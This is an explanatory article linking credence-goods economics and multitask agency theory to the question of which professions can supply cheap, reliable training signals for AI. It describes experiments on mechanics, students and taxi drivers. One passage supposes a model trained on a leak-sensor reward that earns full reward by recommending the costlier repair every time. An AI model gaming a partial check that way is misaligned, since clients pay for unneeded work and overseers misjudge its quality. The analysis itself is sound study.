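# Credence goods and multitask agency theory: which professions can supply cheap training signals to AI

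## What makes an expert's work hard to judge, and why does that matter for training AI?

A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot judge, even after receiving it, whether it was the one they needed. Car repair is the usual example. Suppose a car's cooler leaks and a mechanic stops the leak by fitting a new cooler. A new gasket might have stopped the leak for much less money, but the owner cannot find out, because the car runs equally well after either repair. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) use this repair as their running example in *Credence goods in the literature*, and they include doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, computer specialists and financial advisers among the other experts whose clients face the same problem.

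Economists have studied services whose quality buyers struggle to judge since the 1970s. Developers of AI systems now face a similar difficulty. To train a language model to do the work of a doctor or a lawyer, they need to tell good work from bad many thousands of times, at a price they can afford. This is easy for some kinds of work, such as programming, where tests can check the result. For other kinds, nobody outside the profession can tell, and people inside it may disagree. Two areas of economics bear on this problem, the theory of credence goods and the multitask principal-agent model, which deals with paying someone for work that the payer can measure only in part.

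### What the client can find out

The leaking car can cost its owner money in three ways. If the cooler is broken and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the leak comes back within days. Economists call this undertreatment, a service too small to solve the client's problem. Fitting a new cooler when a new gasket would have fixed the leak is overtreatment, a service larger than the problem requires, with an extra cost that exceeds its extra benefit. A mechanic who fits a gasket and bills for a cooler is overcharging.

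*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot of the car. The owner then knows that the mechanic took the old part out, which makes overcharging difficult. If the owner can also recognise that the part was defective, it protects against overtreatment too. Most owners can't, so they still have to worry that the repair was unnecessary.

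A satisfied client knows he wasn't undertreated, but not what he needed or which treatment he got. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suppose that a problem is either minor or major and that a treatment is either cheap or expensive, with the expensive one able to fix both problems. The client ends up satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. He discovers what he needed and what he got only in the fourth, when a major problem gets the cheap treatment.

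Even that much depends on treatments that always work. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a wisdom tooth that hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, and the paper doesn't take the pain as proof that the dentist neglected anything. It also notes that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed on time. So a customer can't reliably judge from the result whether the work was needed or done carefully.

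In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified the qualities of products by when a buyer can discover them. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives two examples. The style of a dress is a search quality, which a buyer can inspect before paying. The taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality, which a buyer learns by eating it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods to this classification, with repair services as a typical case.

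Economists later disagreed about what the term "credence good" should cover. Some apply it to goods whose buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, such as organic food, low-emission electricity, and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. The car owner has a different problem, because he does not know what he needs. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) describe both usages in *The Economics of Credence Goods* and adopt the one about need, which is also the one that fits professional services.

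As the tuna example suggests, a single purchase can have all three kinds of quality. The posted price of a repair is a search quality, whether the leak stops is an experience quality, and whether the old cooler needed replacing is a credence quality. Most professional work combines all three, so calling a whole profession "hard to judge" overlooks the parts of its work that anyone could check.

### Principal and agent

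Economists call the car owner the principal, the party who wants work done, and the mechanic the agent, the party who does the work and knows more about it. This relationship is central to contract theory, the field for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. Li and Kolotilin (2016), in *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize*, describe the field's subject as the design of formal and informal agreements that motivate people with conflicting interests. The owner's and mechanic's interests can conflict simply because the mechanic earns more on a cooler than on a gasket, even without outright dishonesty.

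*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) gives a small example of such an agreement. A research unit (the agent) tries to produce an innovation worth V to a user (the principal). The unit chooses an effort e, which equals the probability of success and which the user cannot observe. The user promises a payment y for a success and nothing for a failure. The unit raises its effort until the burden of a little more would outweigh the increase in its expected payment. The user anticipates this and picks the y that maximises its own expected gain, e × (V − y). This payment lies strictly between zero and V, because a higher payment induces more effort but leaves the user less of each success. As a result, the unit makes less effort than would be best for the two of them together.

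In Tirole's example, the user pays on success, so success is the performance measure, the observed quantity on which an agent's pay depends. This measure captures everything the user cares about. Most professionals have no such complete measure and work in the setting that the multitask model describes. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* summarises this strand of Holmström's later work as the case of agents who put effort into many tasks while principals observe only some dimensions of performance.

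### How a profession can teach a model

A training signal is any information developers use to change a model's behaviour, such as examples to imitate, outcomes to reward, or judgements of quality. A profession can supply all three, and the car owner's difficulty takes a different form in each.

Developers can train a model to imitate experts using the records their workplaces keep, such as garages' repair orders, hospitals' case notes, law firms' briefs and software companies' code. In the standard procedure, described in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, developers supply prompts with finished answers and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match those answers. Nobody has to grade anything, so this method is cheap wherever records exist. But a garage's repair orders list every cooler the mechanic fitted, without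 marking the ones no car needed. A model that imitates these records faithfully will recommend unneeded coolers about as often as the garage sold them.

The outcome route relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Lambert summarises the procedure for language models as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model's parameters to favour the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. Training by imitation typically passes over its data once or twice, whereas reinforcement learning may reuse the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, so a model can learn a lot from each problem that has a reliable check.

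A verifiable reward is one set by an automatic check, such as comparing a response with a known answer or running a test suite. Lambert gives the sum of all primes below 20 as an example. A short program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs the developers already know. Lambert's group first meant to name the method after "ground truth" answers. "Verifiable" is a broader term, because a test suite can accept many different correct programs and a developer can write one without having a reference solution. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

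For the leaking car, an obvious automatic check would be a sensor that confirms the leak has stopped. The reward would then be the same for a gasket and a cooler. Since a new cooler fixes either problem, a model could earn the full reward by recommending one every time. Developers could correct this by subtracting the cost of the parts from the reward, but they would need to know which parts the repair used and put a figure on any other loss to the client from unneeded treatment. They could do this easily for a cooler, but not for the removal of an appendix.

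Where no automatic check exists, developers rely on people's judgements. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. There is no single correct answer to compare the response with, so whoever scores it has to weigh its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores responses.

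A rubric makes the judgement more explicit. It is a list of criteria, usually written by experts, that a person or another model uses to score an answer. For the car, a rubric might give points for asking where the coolant collects and for ruling out the gasket before recommending a new cooler. One expert can write such a list in an hour, and a model can apply it to thousands of answers. But the score can be only as good as the list, and an experienced mechanic may notice things he would never think to write down.

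The grader's expertise also matters. A grader without training in car repair who is asked to choose between two recommendations knows no more than the car owner did. He can reward a clear and confident explanation, but he can't tell whether the car needed a cooler, and adding more graders like him won't help.

### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Economists and AI researchers use the word "verifiable" to mean different things. In the theory of credence goods, treatment is verifiable if the client can see which service the expert provided, even if the client can't tell whether it was needed. The owner who finds the old cooler in the boot, for example, knows only that it was replaced.

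In contract theory, a fact is verifiable if a court could establish it and so enforce an agreement that depends on it. In one version of Tirole's research example, the user and the research unit can both see whether the innovation is valuable, but a judge cannot, so a contract that pays for "a valuable innovation" is hard to enforce. How much this matters is disputed. Tirole points out that a well-designed contract can generally induce the parties to reveal a fact they both know, as long as the fact still affects what they stand to gain. *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts* also notes that critics have challenged the whole idea of facts that the parties can observe but courts cannot verify.

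Reinforcement learning has the narrowest test of the three, which is whether a program can check the answer. It doesn't require a client to understand the work or a judge to hear evidence.

These meanings partly overlap. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's definition is close to the courtroom one, because it requires that the client both know which treatment he received and be able to prove it. But in ordinary cases, work can be verifiable in one sense and not in another. Suppose a shop owner hires a programmer because her website is slow. Afterwards an automatic test finds that the page loads in under a second, so the result is verifiable in the reinforcement learning sense. The invoice lists forty hours spent rewriting the database code, but the owner cannot read code, and for all she knows the programmer changed one setting in ten minutes. The treatment is therefore not verifiable to her in the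 credence goods sense. A court could probably settle the matter by appointing a second programmer to review the record of changes, though this would perhaps cost more than the invoice. The speed test also doesn't show whether the site needed a rewrite at all.

Another gap, which better checking cannot close, is that a contract may leave out a quality that later matters. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant that signs a long-term contract with the coal mine next door. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many possible impurities for the contract to list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of it. Ash is easy to measure, but nobody knew when the contract was signed that it would need measuring. A test suite or a rubric can fail in the same way, since it covers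 only what its writers thought of in advance.

### Where a good signal is cheap

Verification cost is the time and money it takes to establish whether a piece of work was good, and it can vary within a single job as well as between professions. The common intuition is that it is low for code and high for advice, so AI should improve quickly at programming and slowly at medicine or law. That is a sensible first approximation, but a coarse one. In the case of the slow website, a cheap and reliable test covered the speed of the page but not the size of the job, which no test covered. Advice is similarly uneven. A program can instantly check the arithmetic in a tax adviser's return, but the choice between two legal ways of structuring a business may take years to prove right or wrong.

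The theory of credence goods divides the question of whether an expert's work was good into three: whether the service was enough, whether it was more than the client needed, and whether it matched the bill. Each has its own verification cost, and the theory describes when an expert will serve a client honestly even though the client can answer only some of them. The multitask model describes what happens to the unmeasured part of a job when pay for the measured part rises. A developer choosing what to train on needs to know which professions, and which parts of their work, can cheaply provide a trustworthy signal of expert quality, and whether the two theories give a different answer from intuition.

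## How does the credence goods model work, and when does it predict honest service?

Dulleck and Kerschbamer published the standard model of credence goods in 2006. Earlier models had reached conflicting conclusions about when experts cheat, and the two economists traced most of the conflict to differences in a few assumptions. The expert in their model cares only about money, so she treats a client honestly only when the prices and rules leave her nothing to gain by cheating.

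### The steps of the game

The client knows only the probability h that his problem is major rather than minor. The minor treatment costs the expert c₁. The major one, which fixes either problem, costs her a larger amount, c₂. A solved problem is worth v to the client and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Events then run in this order:

1. The expert posts two prices, p₁ for the minor treatment and p₂ for the major one.
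2. The client sees both prices and decides whether to go to her. If he stays away, each side gets a fixed amount.
3. Chance decides whether his problem is minor or major.
4. The expert diagnoses the problem and provides one of the two treatments.
5. She charges one of the two posted prices.

The expert's profit is the price she charged minus the cost of the treatment she provided. The client gains v minus that price if the treatment works, and loses the price if it doesn't.

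Dulleck and colleagues gave these quantities simple values in their 2011 laboratory experiment that fit the leaking car well. Half of the clients need the major treatment. A gasket costs the mechanic 2, a cooler costs her 6, and a working car is worth 10 to its owner. Without trade, each side gets 1.6. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 11.

With these numbers, undertreatment does the most damage. An owner with a broken cooler who gets a gasket loses a repair worth 10, and the mechanic saves only 4, so together they are 6 worse off. Overtreatment wastes 4, the difference in cost between the cooler and the gasket. Overcharging wastes nothing directly, because it only moves money from the owner to the mechanic. But Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that clients who fear overcharging may put off repairs, collect extra opinions or leave the market.

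Honest treatment costs the mechanic 4 on average and produces a car worth 10, which leaves 6 for the two sides to share. If she always fits a cooler, they share 4. If she always fits a gasket, only half the cars run, and they share 5 − 2 = 3, slightly less than the 3.2 they have between them without trade.

### Four sets of rules

Two rules can restrict the expert. Liability means she cannot provide the minor treatment to a client who needs the major one. Verifiability of treatment means she cannot charge for the major treatment after providing the minor one. Either, both or neither may apply. The table gives the prediction for each case, assuming the client has only one expert to go to and she therefore sets the highest whole-number prices he will accept.

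| Rules | What the expert does | Prices | Expert's average profit | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Would fit a gasket every time and bill for a cooler | No trade | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Liability only | Treats correctly, always charges the higher price | Higher price of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability only | Treats and bills honestly | 6 and 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | Treats and bills honestly | 6 and 10, 7 and 9, or 8 and 8 | 4 | 2 |

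With neither rule, the mechanic does best by providing the cheapest treatment and charging the higher price, whatever is wrong with the car. The owner expects this, and because a gasket fixes only half of all cars, the service is worth 5 to him on average. Each of them would get 1.6 by not trading, so he will pay at most 3.4. The mechanic spends 2 on the treatment and needs at least 3.6, so no price satisfies them both.

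The market doesn't always collapse in this case. If a running car were worth 12 instead of 10, a gasket would be worth 6 to owners on average, and a price of 4 would leave each side with a gain of 2. Trade would happen, but every owner with a broken cooler would pay for a useless gasket.

Liability alone is enough to ensure that every car gets the right repair. The mechanic has to fit a cooler if the car needs one. If it needs only a gasket, fitting a gasket saves her 4, because the owner can't see which part she used and pays the same either way. But she can still overcharge. If she posts prices of 4 and 8, she will charge 8 even when she fits a gasket. The owner expects this, so he ignores the lower price and accepts as long as the higher one is no more than 8. Half the bills are therefore false, and anyone who relied on them would misjudge what the garage had done.

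The expert might as well post a single price, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer predict this outcome. They suggest American health maintenance organisations as an example, since these provide medical care to each member for a fixed fee. They add that this may be naive, because a fixed fee rewards undertreatment when there is no liability, and these organisations have sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability.

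### Why verifiability needs equal markups

A mechanic can't overcharge an owner who can see which part she fitted, but she can still fit the wrong one. Her choice depends on the markup for each repair, which is its price minus its cost to her. If a gasket repair is priced at 5 and a cooler repair at 9, she earns 3 on either. She has no reason to prefer one, so she fits the part the car needs, and the owner pays 7 on average for a repair worth 10.

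If the mechanic charges 6 for a gasket and 9 for a cooler, she earns 4 on a gasket and 3 on a cooler, so she fits gaskets in every car. The owner would pay 6 for a service worth 5 on average, so he stays away. Raising the gasket price by 1 has stopped trade, even though the cooler price hasn't changed.

The prediction also changes abruptly with the price of a cooler. If a gasket costs the owner 5 and a cooler costs him 8, the mechanic always fits a gasket, and the owner's average gain is 0. If the cooler costs 9, she treats him honestly, and he gains 3 on average. If it costs 10, she always fits a cooler, and his average gain is 0 again. Honest treatment requires the markups on the two repairs to be exactly equal, p₂ − c₂ = p₁ − c₁.

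A selfish expert chooses such prices because the client can work out what any other pair would lead her to do. If he expected a gasket whatever the fault, he would pay at most 3, which leaves her a profit of 1. If he expected a cooler whatever the fault, he would pay at most 8, which leaves her 2. If he expected honest treatment, he would accept prices of 6 for the gasket and 10 for the cooler, which leave her 4 on either repair. Any waste her prices would cause reduces what he is willing to pay, so she bears the cost. Prices of 5 and 9 would also lead to honest treatment, but she has no reason to charge so little unless she has rivals.

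When liability holds as well, the mechanic can't undertreat, and only overtreatment remains possible. To prevent it, the markup on the gasket must be at least as large as the markup on the cooler. Prices of 6 and 9, which stopped trade under verifiability alone, now lead to honest treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this case to a taxi ride. The meter makes the distance verifiable, paying on arrival serves as liability, and the fixed part of the fare makes short trips relatively profitable, which discourages detours.

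Competition mostly changes who gets the gain. When each client in the experiment can choose among four experts, the predicted prices under verifiability fall to either 3 and 7 or 4 and 8, and treatment stays honest. With neither rule, competition brings clients back to the market but doesn't improve the service. An expert who can serve several clients will accept a price of 3, for a profit of 1 on each, and will give every client a gasket.

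### How much the equal-markup result assumes

When markups are equal, the expert earns the same whether she cheats or is honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert provides the right treatment, and that everyone knows this. Without that assumption, the model has other equilibria, in which clients believe that experts with equal markups mistreat them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider these implausible, because even slight guilt about mistreating a client would lead an indifferent expert to be honest.

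The client also has to know the expert's costs. Unless a car owner knows what a gasket and a cooler cost the garage, he can't tell that prices of 5 and 9 are safe and prices of 6 and 9 are not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it "a very strong assumption" that clients know these costs. With liability alone, the owner needs to know less, because he only has to look at the higher price.

Some markets seem to have equal markups. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate, and travel agents earn similar margins on different bookings. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. Equal markups would require the garage to earn as much on the fuse as on the engine, and most customers would be outraged by a fuse at that price. So the garage earns more on engines, and customers have reason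 to worry that it will replace the engine when the car only needs a fuse.

A mechanic with more work than she can handle is a partial exception. Replacing an engine takes hours she could have spent on other cars, so she is indifferent between the engine job and other work if she earns the same per hour on each. Customers also find an equal hourly rate easier to accept. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest choosing an expert with a long queue.

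The rules are also hard to apply. A bad repair may hold for months, and a car may break down again through no fault of the mechanic. In medicine a correct treatment may fail, and a court can't easily tell whether a patient is still in pain. Verifiability requires a customer who is shown an old part to know what it is and that it came from his car.

### Clients who differ

The model assumes that all clients have the same h and the same v, which is never strictly true. Differences among clients matter when the expert has market power. Suppose that treatment is verifiable and prices need not be whole numbers. Suppose also that half the car owners have a one-in-four chance of a broken cooler, the other half have a three-in-four chance, and the mechanic can't tell them apart. No owner will pay more than 8.4 on average, because he gets 1.6 by staying away.

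If the mechanic posts one pair of prices with equal markups that every owner will accept, her markup can be at most 3.4. She earns more by making two offers. The first is honest treatment at 7.4 for a gasket and 11.4 for a cooler, which costs a low-risk owner 8.4 on average. The second is a new cooler for 8.4, whatever is wrong with the car. High-risk owners would pay 10.4 on average under the first offer, so they take the second, and a quarter of them get a cooler they didn't need. She earns 5.4 on each low-risk owner and 2.4 on each high-risk one, an average of 3.9 per owner.

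Her second offer is cheaper because it comes without advice. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov show in *Too Much or Too Little?* (2023) that sellers in such markets generally discriminate through how much advice they offer. If clients differ mainly in the expected cost of serving them, as the car owners do, the result is overtreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report that undertreatment appears instead when clients differ in how much they value a solution. They see a similar pattern in computer retailing, where some buyers go to a warehouse with a few cheap models and others pay a specialist dealer for advice.

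### Second opinions

The owner who pays 11.4 for a cooler pays more than the working car is worth to him. He does so only because, in the model, he must accept treatment once the expert has made a diagnosis. This assumption is reasonable for a gearbox that the mechanic has already taken apart, but less so for a prescription, which the patient can take elsewhere.

When the client is free to leave, liability alone no longer gives an efficient result. Suppose competition has pushed the single price down to the average cost of a repair, which is 4, and each visit to a garage costs the owner 1 in time and diagnosis. Owners who need a gasket then subsidise owners who need a cooler. A rival who only replaces gaskets can charge anything under 3 and attract every owner for a first visit. The other garages are left with the broken coolers, which cost 6 each to repair, and must raise their price to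 6.

Asher Wolinsky described this outcome in 1993. Some experts specialise in minor problems and others in major ones, and clients try the cheap expert first. Wolinsky's example was the backyard garage that does small repairs and the certified dealer that does everything. The cheap expert has no reason to exaggerate, because a client who is told his problem is major will leave. Everyone gets the right treatment at an honest price, but half the owners pay for two visits, so the average total cost is 5.5 instead of 5. In general, specialisation occurs when a visit costs less than (1 − h)(c₂ − c₁), which is 2 for the car. If clients can verify which treatment they received, competing experts can price each treatment close to its own cost, so a second visit saves nothing and clients don't make one.

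If an outside authority fixes the prices, mechanics may overcharge some of the time, though the owners' willingness to leave limits how often. Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter analysed this pattern in 1987. Suppose that liability holds, treatment is not verifiable, the prices are 4 and 6, and a visit costs one third. In the equilibrium given by Dulleck and Kerschbamer's equations, mechanics call half of the minor problems major, and owners on their first visit reject two out of three major diagnoses. Owners on their second visit always accept, so overall a mechanic who exaggerates a minor problem is accepted half the time. He earns 4 when the owner accepts, an average of 2, which is what he would earn for certain by telling the truth.

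### Diagnosis that takes effort or skill

So far the expert has diagnosed every problem correctly and without hidden effort. Suppose instead that a proper diagnosis takes effort that the owner can't observe and that lowers the mechanic's payoff by 0.5. Under verifiability, with prices of 6 and 10, she earns 4 whichever part she fits. Her payoff is therefore 4 if she guesses and 3.5 if she diagnoses the car, so the equal markups that remove her reason to cheat also remove her reason to diagnose the car.

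Liability with a single price of 8 works better here. A mechanic who skips the diagnosis has to fit a cooler every time to be safe, and earns 2. If she diagnoses the fault, she fits a gasket in half the cars and earns 3.5 after the cost of her effort. She will keep diagnosing as long as the effort costs her less than 2.

In 2003, Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky modeled a market where clients can collect several opinions but cannot observe how much effort each expert puts into a diagnosis. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and notes that efficient equilibria do not always exist when effort is hidden. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, even the second-best outcome requires fixed prices.

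Liu and his co-authors' own model varies skill instead of effort. Some experts always diagnose correctly and others do so only with some probability. It may be efficient for a bad enough diagnostician to ignore her own diagnosis. Take a mechanic who is right with probability q whichever fault the car has. In half her errors she fits a cooler when the car needs only a gasket, which wastes 4, and in the other half she fits a gasket when it needs a cooler, which loses 6. Following her diagnosis produces 6 − 5(1 − q) on average, while fitting a cooler every time produces 4. She should fit a cooler every time unless her diagnosis is right more than 60% of the time.

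The market in this model remains efficient if clients can see how skilled an expert is. If they can't, Liu and colleagues find several equilibria. An efficient outcome is always possible, at least when indifferent experts choose what is best for the client. But a poor diagnostician may also charge the same equal-markup prices as a good one and act on a diagnosis she should ignore, or both may give every client the same treatment, which wastes the good one's skill. In that last case, adding more skilled experts or making the unskilled ones slightly better has no effect. A large enough improvement in the unskilled experts' ability guarantees an efficient outcome, and Liu and colleagues mention better education and AI diagnostic tools as ways to achieve it. Certification can also help by showing clients which experts are skilled.

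### A reputation to protect

Letting clients remember who treated them well should do little to prevent cheating in a game with a known last round. A selfish expert has no reason to protect her reputation in the last round, so clients expect her to cheat then. That removes her reason to behave well in the round before, and so on back to the start. Dulleck and colleagues therefore predict that reputation alone will have no effect over their 16 rounds, but that it may have one when clients can also choose among experts and neither rule holds. A client can then reward good treatment by returning to the same expert at no cost to himself, which can support correct treatment in the early rounds.

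Reputation can also do harm, as Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed in 2003 with a model of two kinds of expert. Good experts want what their clients want, and bad experts always recommend the major treatment. A good mechanic who recommends a new cooler therefore looks like a bad one, even when the cooler is broken. To protect her reputation she recommends gaskets too often, and clients who understand this stop trusting her advice. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, summarise the result by saying that good experts' efforts to avoid a bad reputation eliminate profitable trade.

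Hu and Lei reach a similarly discouraging conclusion about monitoring. In their model, treatment is verifiable and the client chooses a treatment after hearing the expert's report. With some probability, a monitor forces the expert to report her diagnosis truthfully. Above a certain level of monitoring, she sets prices that leave the client no gain. Further monitoring makes the client trust her reports more, but only she benefits because she charges him for that added trust.

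### Experts who dislike cheating

Real experts may have a conscience. Dulleck and colleagues model this in the working paper on their experiment by subtracting α from an expert's profit if she undertreats a client, β if she overtreats him and γ if she overcharges him. Each expert has her own values of α, β and γ.

This makes the abrupt changes in the basic model gradual. At prices of 6 and 9 under verifiability, a mechanic gains only 1 by fitting a gasket when the car needs a cooler, so any mechanic whose α is above 1 will refuse. More experts cheat as prices move further from equal markups. Overcharging also becomes more common as the gap between the two prices grows.

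Conscience can make trade possible even in the market with neither rule. Undertreatment saves a mechanic 4, so only mechanics with an α of at least 4 resist it. If an owner believes that 52% of mechanics are this conscientious, he expects a repair worth 7.6 on average and can pay 6. At that price a conscientious mechanic earns 2 on average, which is better than not trading. Dulleck and colleagues call clients optimistic if they believe the share of conscientious mechanics is at least this high.

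*Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) models an expert who dislikes lying but also makes honest mistakes. Liability holds, treatment is not verifiable, and the expert names a price only after the diagnosis. She always recognises a serious problem but sometimes mistakes a mild one for a serious one. When she recognises a mild problem, she exaggerates it if the extra profit outweighs her own dislike of lying. Honest and dishonest experts therefore coexist, and clients refuse prices that seem unfair.

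Lies are harder to detect when experts can also make mistakes. Suppose that half of all problems are serious and that experts mistake one mild problem in five for a serious one. If all experts report what they believe, a client told that his problem is serious can be 83% confident that it is. If half of the experts who recognise a mild problem lie and call it serious, his confidence should fall to about 63%, and he can't tell from the diagnosis whether the problem is serious, the expert made a mistake or the expert lied.

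## How do real experts behave when clients cannot check them?

According to the standard model, either liability or verifiability is enough to get every client the right treatment. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in the laboratory, and only liability worked as predicted. Other researchers have taken cars and computers with planted faults to repair shops, or have compared how experts treat more and less knowledgeable clients.

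### The 2011 experiment

The participants were 936 students in groups of four sellers and four clients. They played 16 rounds with the costs and values used above for the gasket and the cooler, and earned 14 euros each on average. After each round a client saw what he had earned, from which he could work out the price he had paid and whether the treatment had worked.

The experiment tested all sixteen combinations of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, with each factor either present or absent. With reputation, clients could recognise a seller and remember how she had treated them, but couldn't see how she had treated anyone else. With competition, a client saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller. Without competition, the computer matched him with one at random.

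In the table, undertreatment is the share of major problems that got the minor treatment, and overtreatment is the share of minor problems that got the major one. Overcharging is how often sellers who correctly gave the minor treatment billed for the major one. The last column shows how much of the possible gain from trade buyers and sellers achieved. A dash means the rules made the offence impossible.

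| Rules | Market | Trade | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Over-charging | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Basic | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
| Neither | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 6% | 62% | 27% |
| Neither | Competition | 73% | 73% | 8% | 79% | 13% |
| Neither | Both | 85% | 64% | 10% | 62% | 14% |
| Liability | Basic | 82% | – | 3% | 75% | 84% |
| Liability | Reputation | 76% | – | 8% | 70% | 72% |
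| Liability | Competition | 99% | – | 6% | 70% | 92% |
| Liability | Both | 98% | – | 13% | 66% | 96% |
| Verifiability | Basic | 50% | 60% | 5% | – | 16% |
| Verifiability | Reputation | 60% | 38% | 12% | – | 30% |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | 13% | – | 34% |
| Verifiability | Both | 93% | 36% | 19% | – | 46% |
| Liability and verifiability | Basic | 82% | – | 3% | – | 81% |
| Liability and verifiability | Reputation | 76% | – | 7% | – | 71% |
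| Liability and verifiability | Competition | 98% | – | 12% | – | 88% |
| Liability and verifiability | Both | 99% | – | 9% | – | 93% |

With neither rule, the basic market should have collapsed, but clients traded 45% of the time. They earned an average of 1.00 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have got without trading. Thirteen of the 48 sellers gave every client the minor treatment and charged for the major one, while 27% of the sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although the rules didn't reward it.

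With liability, the results were almost exactly what the model predicts. Trade rose to 82%, and sellers and clients achieved 84% of the possible gain. Sellers billed falsely in three quarters of the cases where they could, but this cost clients little because sellers usually set their two prices close together.

Verifiability should have worked equally well, but it made almost no difference. Trade took place 50% of the time, and the gain achieved was slightly lower than with no rule. Dulleck and colleagues concede that this result undermines advice two of them had given five years earlier, to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot. Clients did learn from bad experiences, though slowly. They traded in 57% of the rounds that followed a successful treatment and in 32% of those that followed undertreatment.

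### Why verifiability failed

The immediate reason is that sellers rarely chose the equal markups that the model requires. Under verifiability, only about 4% of price pairs had them. The most common pair was 6 for the minor treatment (a gasket) and 8 for the major one (a cooler). At these prices, an honest seller and her client would each gain 3 on average, which looks fair. But she earns 4 on a gasket and only 2 on a cooler, so she has an incentive to undertreat.

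That doesn't explain everything, because even sellers who set equal markups overtreated 40% of minor problems, with nothing to gain from it.

Dulleck and colleagues think this is because many sellers care how their own earnings compare with the client's. Suppose a seller charges 4 for a gasket and 8 for a cooler, and the car needs a gasket. She earns 2 whichever she fits, but the owner gains 6 from the gasket and only 2 from the cooler. A seller who resents earning less than her client can fit the cooler and make their gains equal without losing any money. At these prices, sellers overtreated 38% of the time.

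When sellers earn the same markup whatever they sell, they lose no money by being honest, but a spiteful seller also loses none by harming the client. Without equal markups or liability, the model already assumes the worst of every seller, so kind sellers can only improve the result. Liability is safer than equal markups because fitting an unneeded cooler costs the seller money without hurting the client, so neither a selfish seller nor a spiteful one has a reason to do it.

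A follow-up experiment with 128 participants supports this account. In a survey of laboratory and field research, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report that fewer than a quarter of the sellers in this experiment purely maximised profit. Some of the rest were generous, and others were envious or spiteful. Kerschbamer and Sutter conclude that a good rule has to work for a mixture of experts, and that selecting doctors and mechanics for their attitude to clients may be as important as selecting them for their training.

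Clients' reactions may also have played a part. Clients notice undertreatment, and it leaves them with a loss rather than just a smaller gain. Liability prevents undertreatment, and clients may not have minded the cheating they couldn't see.

### Competition, reputation and real mechanics

Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought clients into the market, but it didn't make sellers more honest. With neither rule, undertreatment was 73% with competition and 53% without. The 2017 survey reports this as a significant increase, but the original paper found no clear effect. The extra trade was worth little because most clients with major problems paid for a treatment that failed.

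Reputation helped sellers more than clients. When neither rule applied, clients who could recognise sellers traded more often, and sellers overcharged them less. But sellers undertreated them just as often, and clients still earned less than if they had not traded. In a later experiment with 320 participants, Wanda Mimra and colleagues showed clients each seller's record with all other clients. This didn't significantly reduce undertreatment either, perhaps because clients can't tell from a record of successful repairs which ones were unnecessary.

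Because students are not experts, Adrian Beck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 car mechanics as sellers and compared them with 140 students. As before, liability improved the market but verifiability didn't. The mechanics overtreated more than the students at first, but the difference faded over the rounds. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that mechanics bring a habit from work, where customers notice a failed repair but rarely notice an unnecessary one.

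### Undercover clients

In an audit, researchers pose as ordinary clients with a problem whose solution they already know. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports an audit of 348 taxi rides in Athens. Three researchers, each carrying a GPS logger, left the same stand for the same destination, one shortly after another. One only named the destination, in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he didn't know the city. The third said both things in English.

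Drivers took both Greek-speaking and English-speaking strangers on detours of roughly 5% of the distance. The tariff is the same throughout Greece, so only the English speakers seemed unlikely to know it, and drivers overcharged them on 23% of rides, compared with 6% for Greek speakers. An inflated bill cost the passenger about 3 euros extra, while the detours cost less than 1 euro on average. A passenger's apparent income made no difference. Most drivers were honest even with foreigners they would probably never see again, which the model of a purely selfish expert doesn't predict.

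Experts also cheat more when someone else is paying. In a second Athens study, with 400 rides, some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers were about 17% more likely to overcharge them, but did not take them on longer detours.

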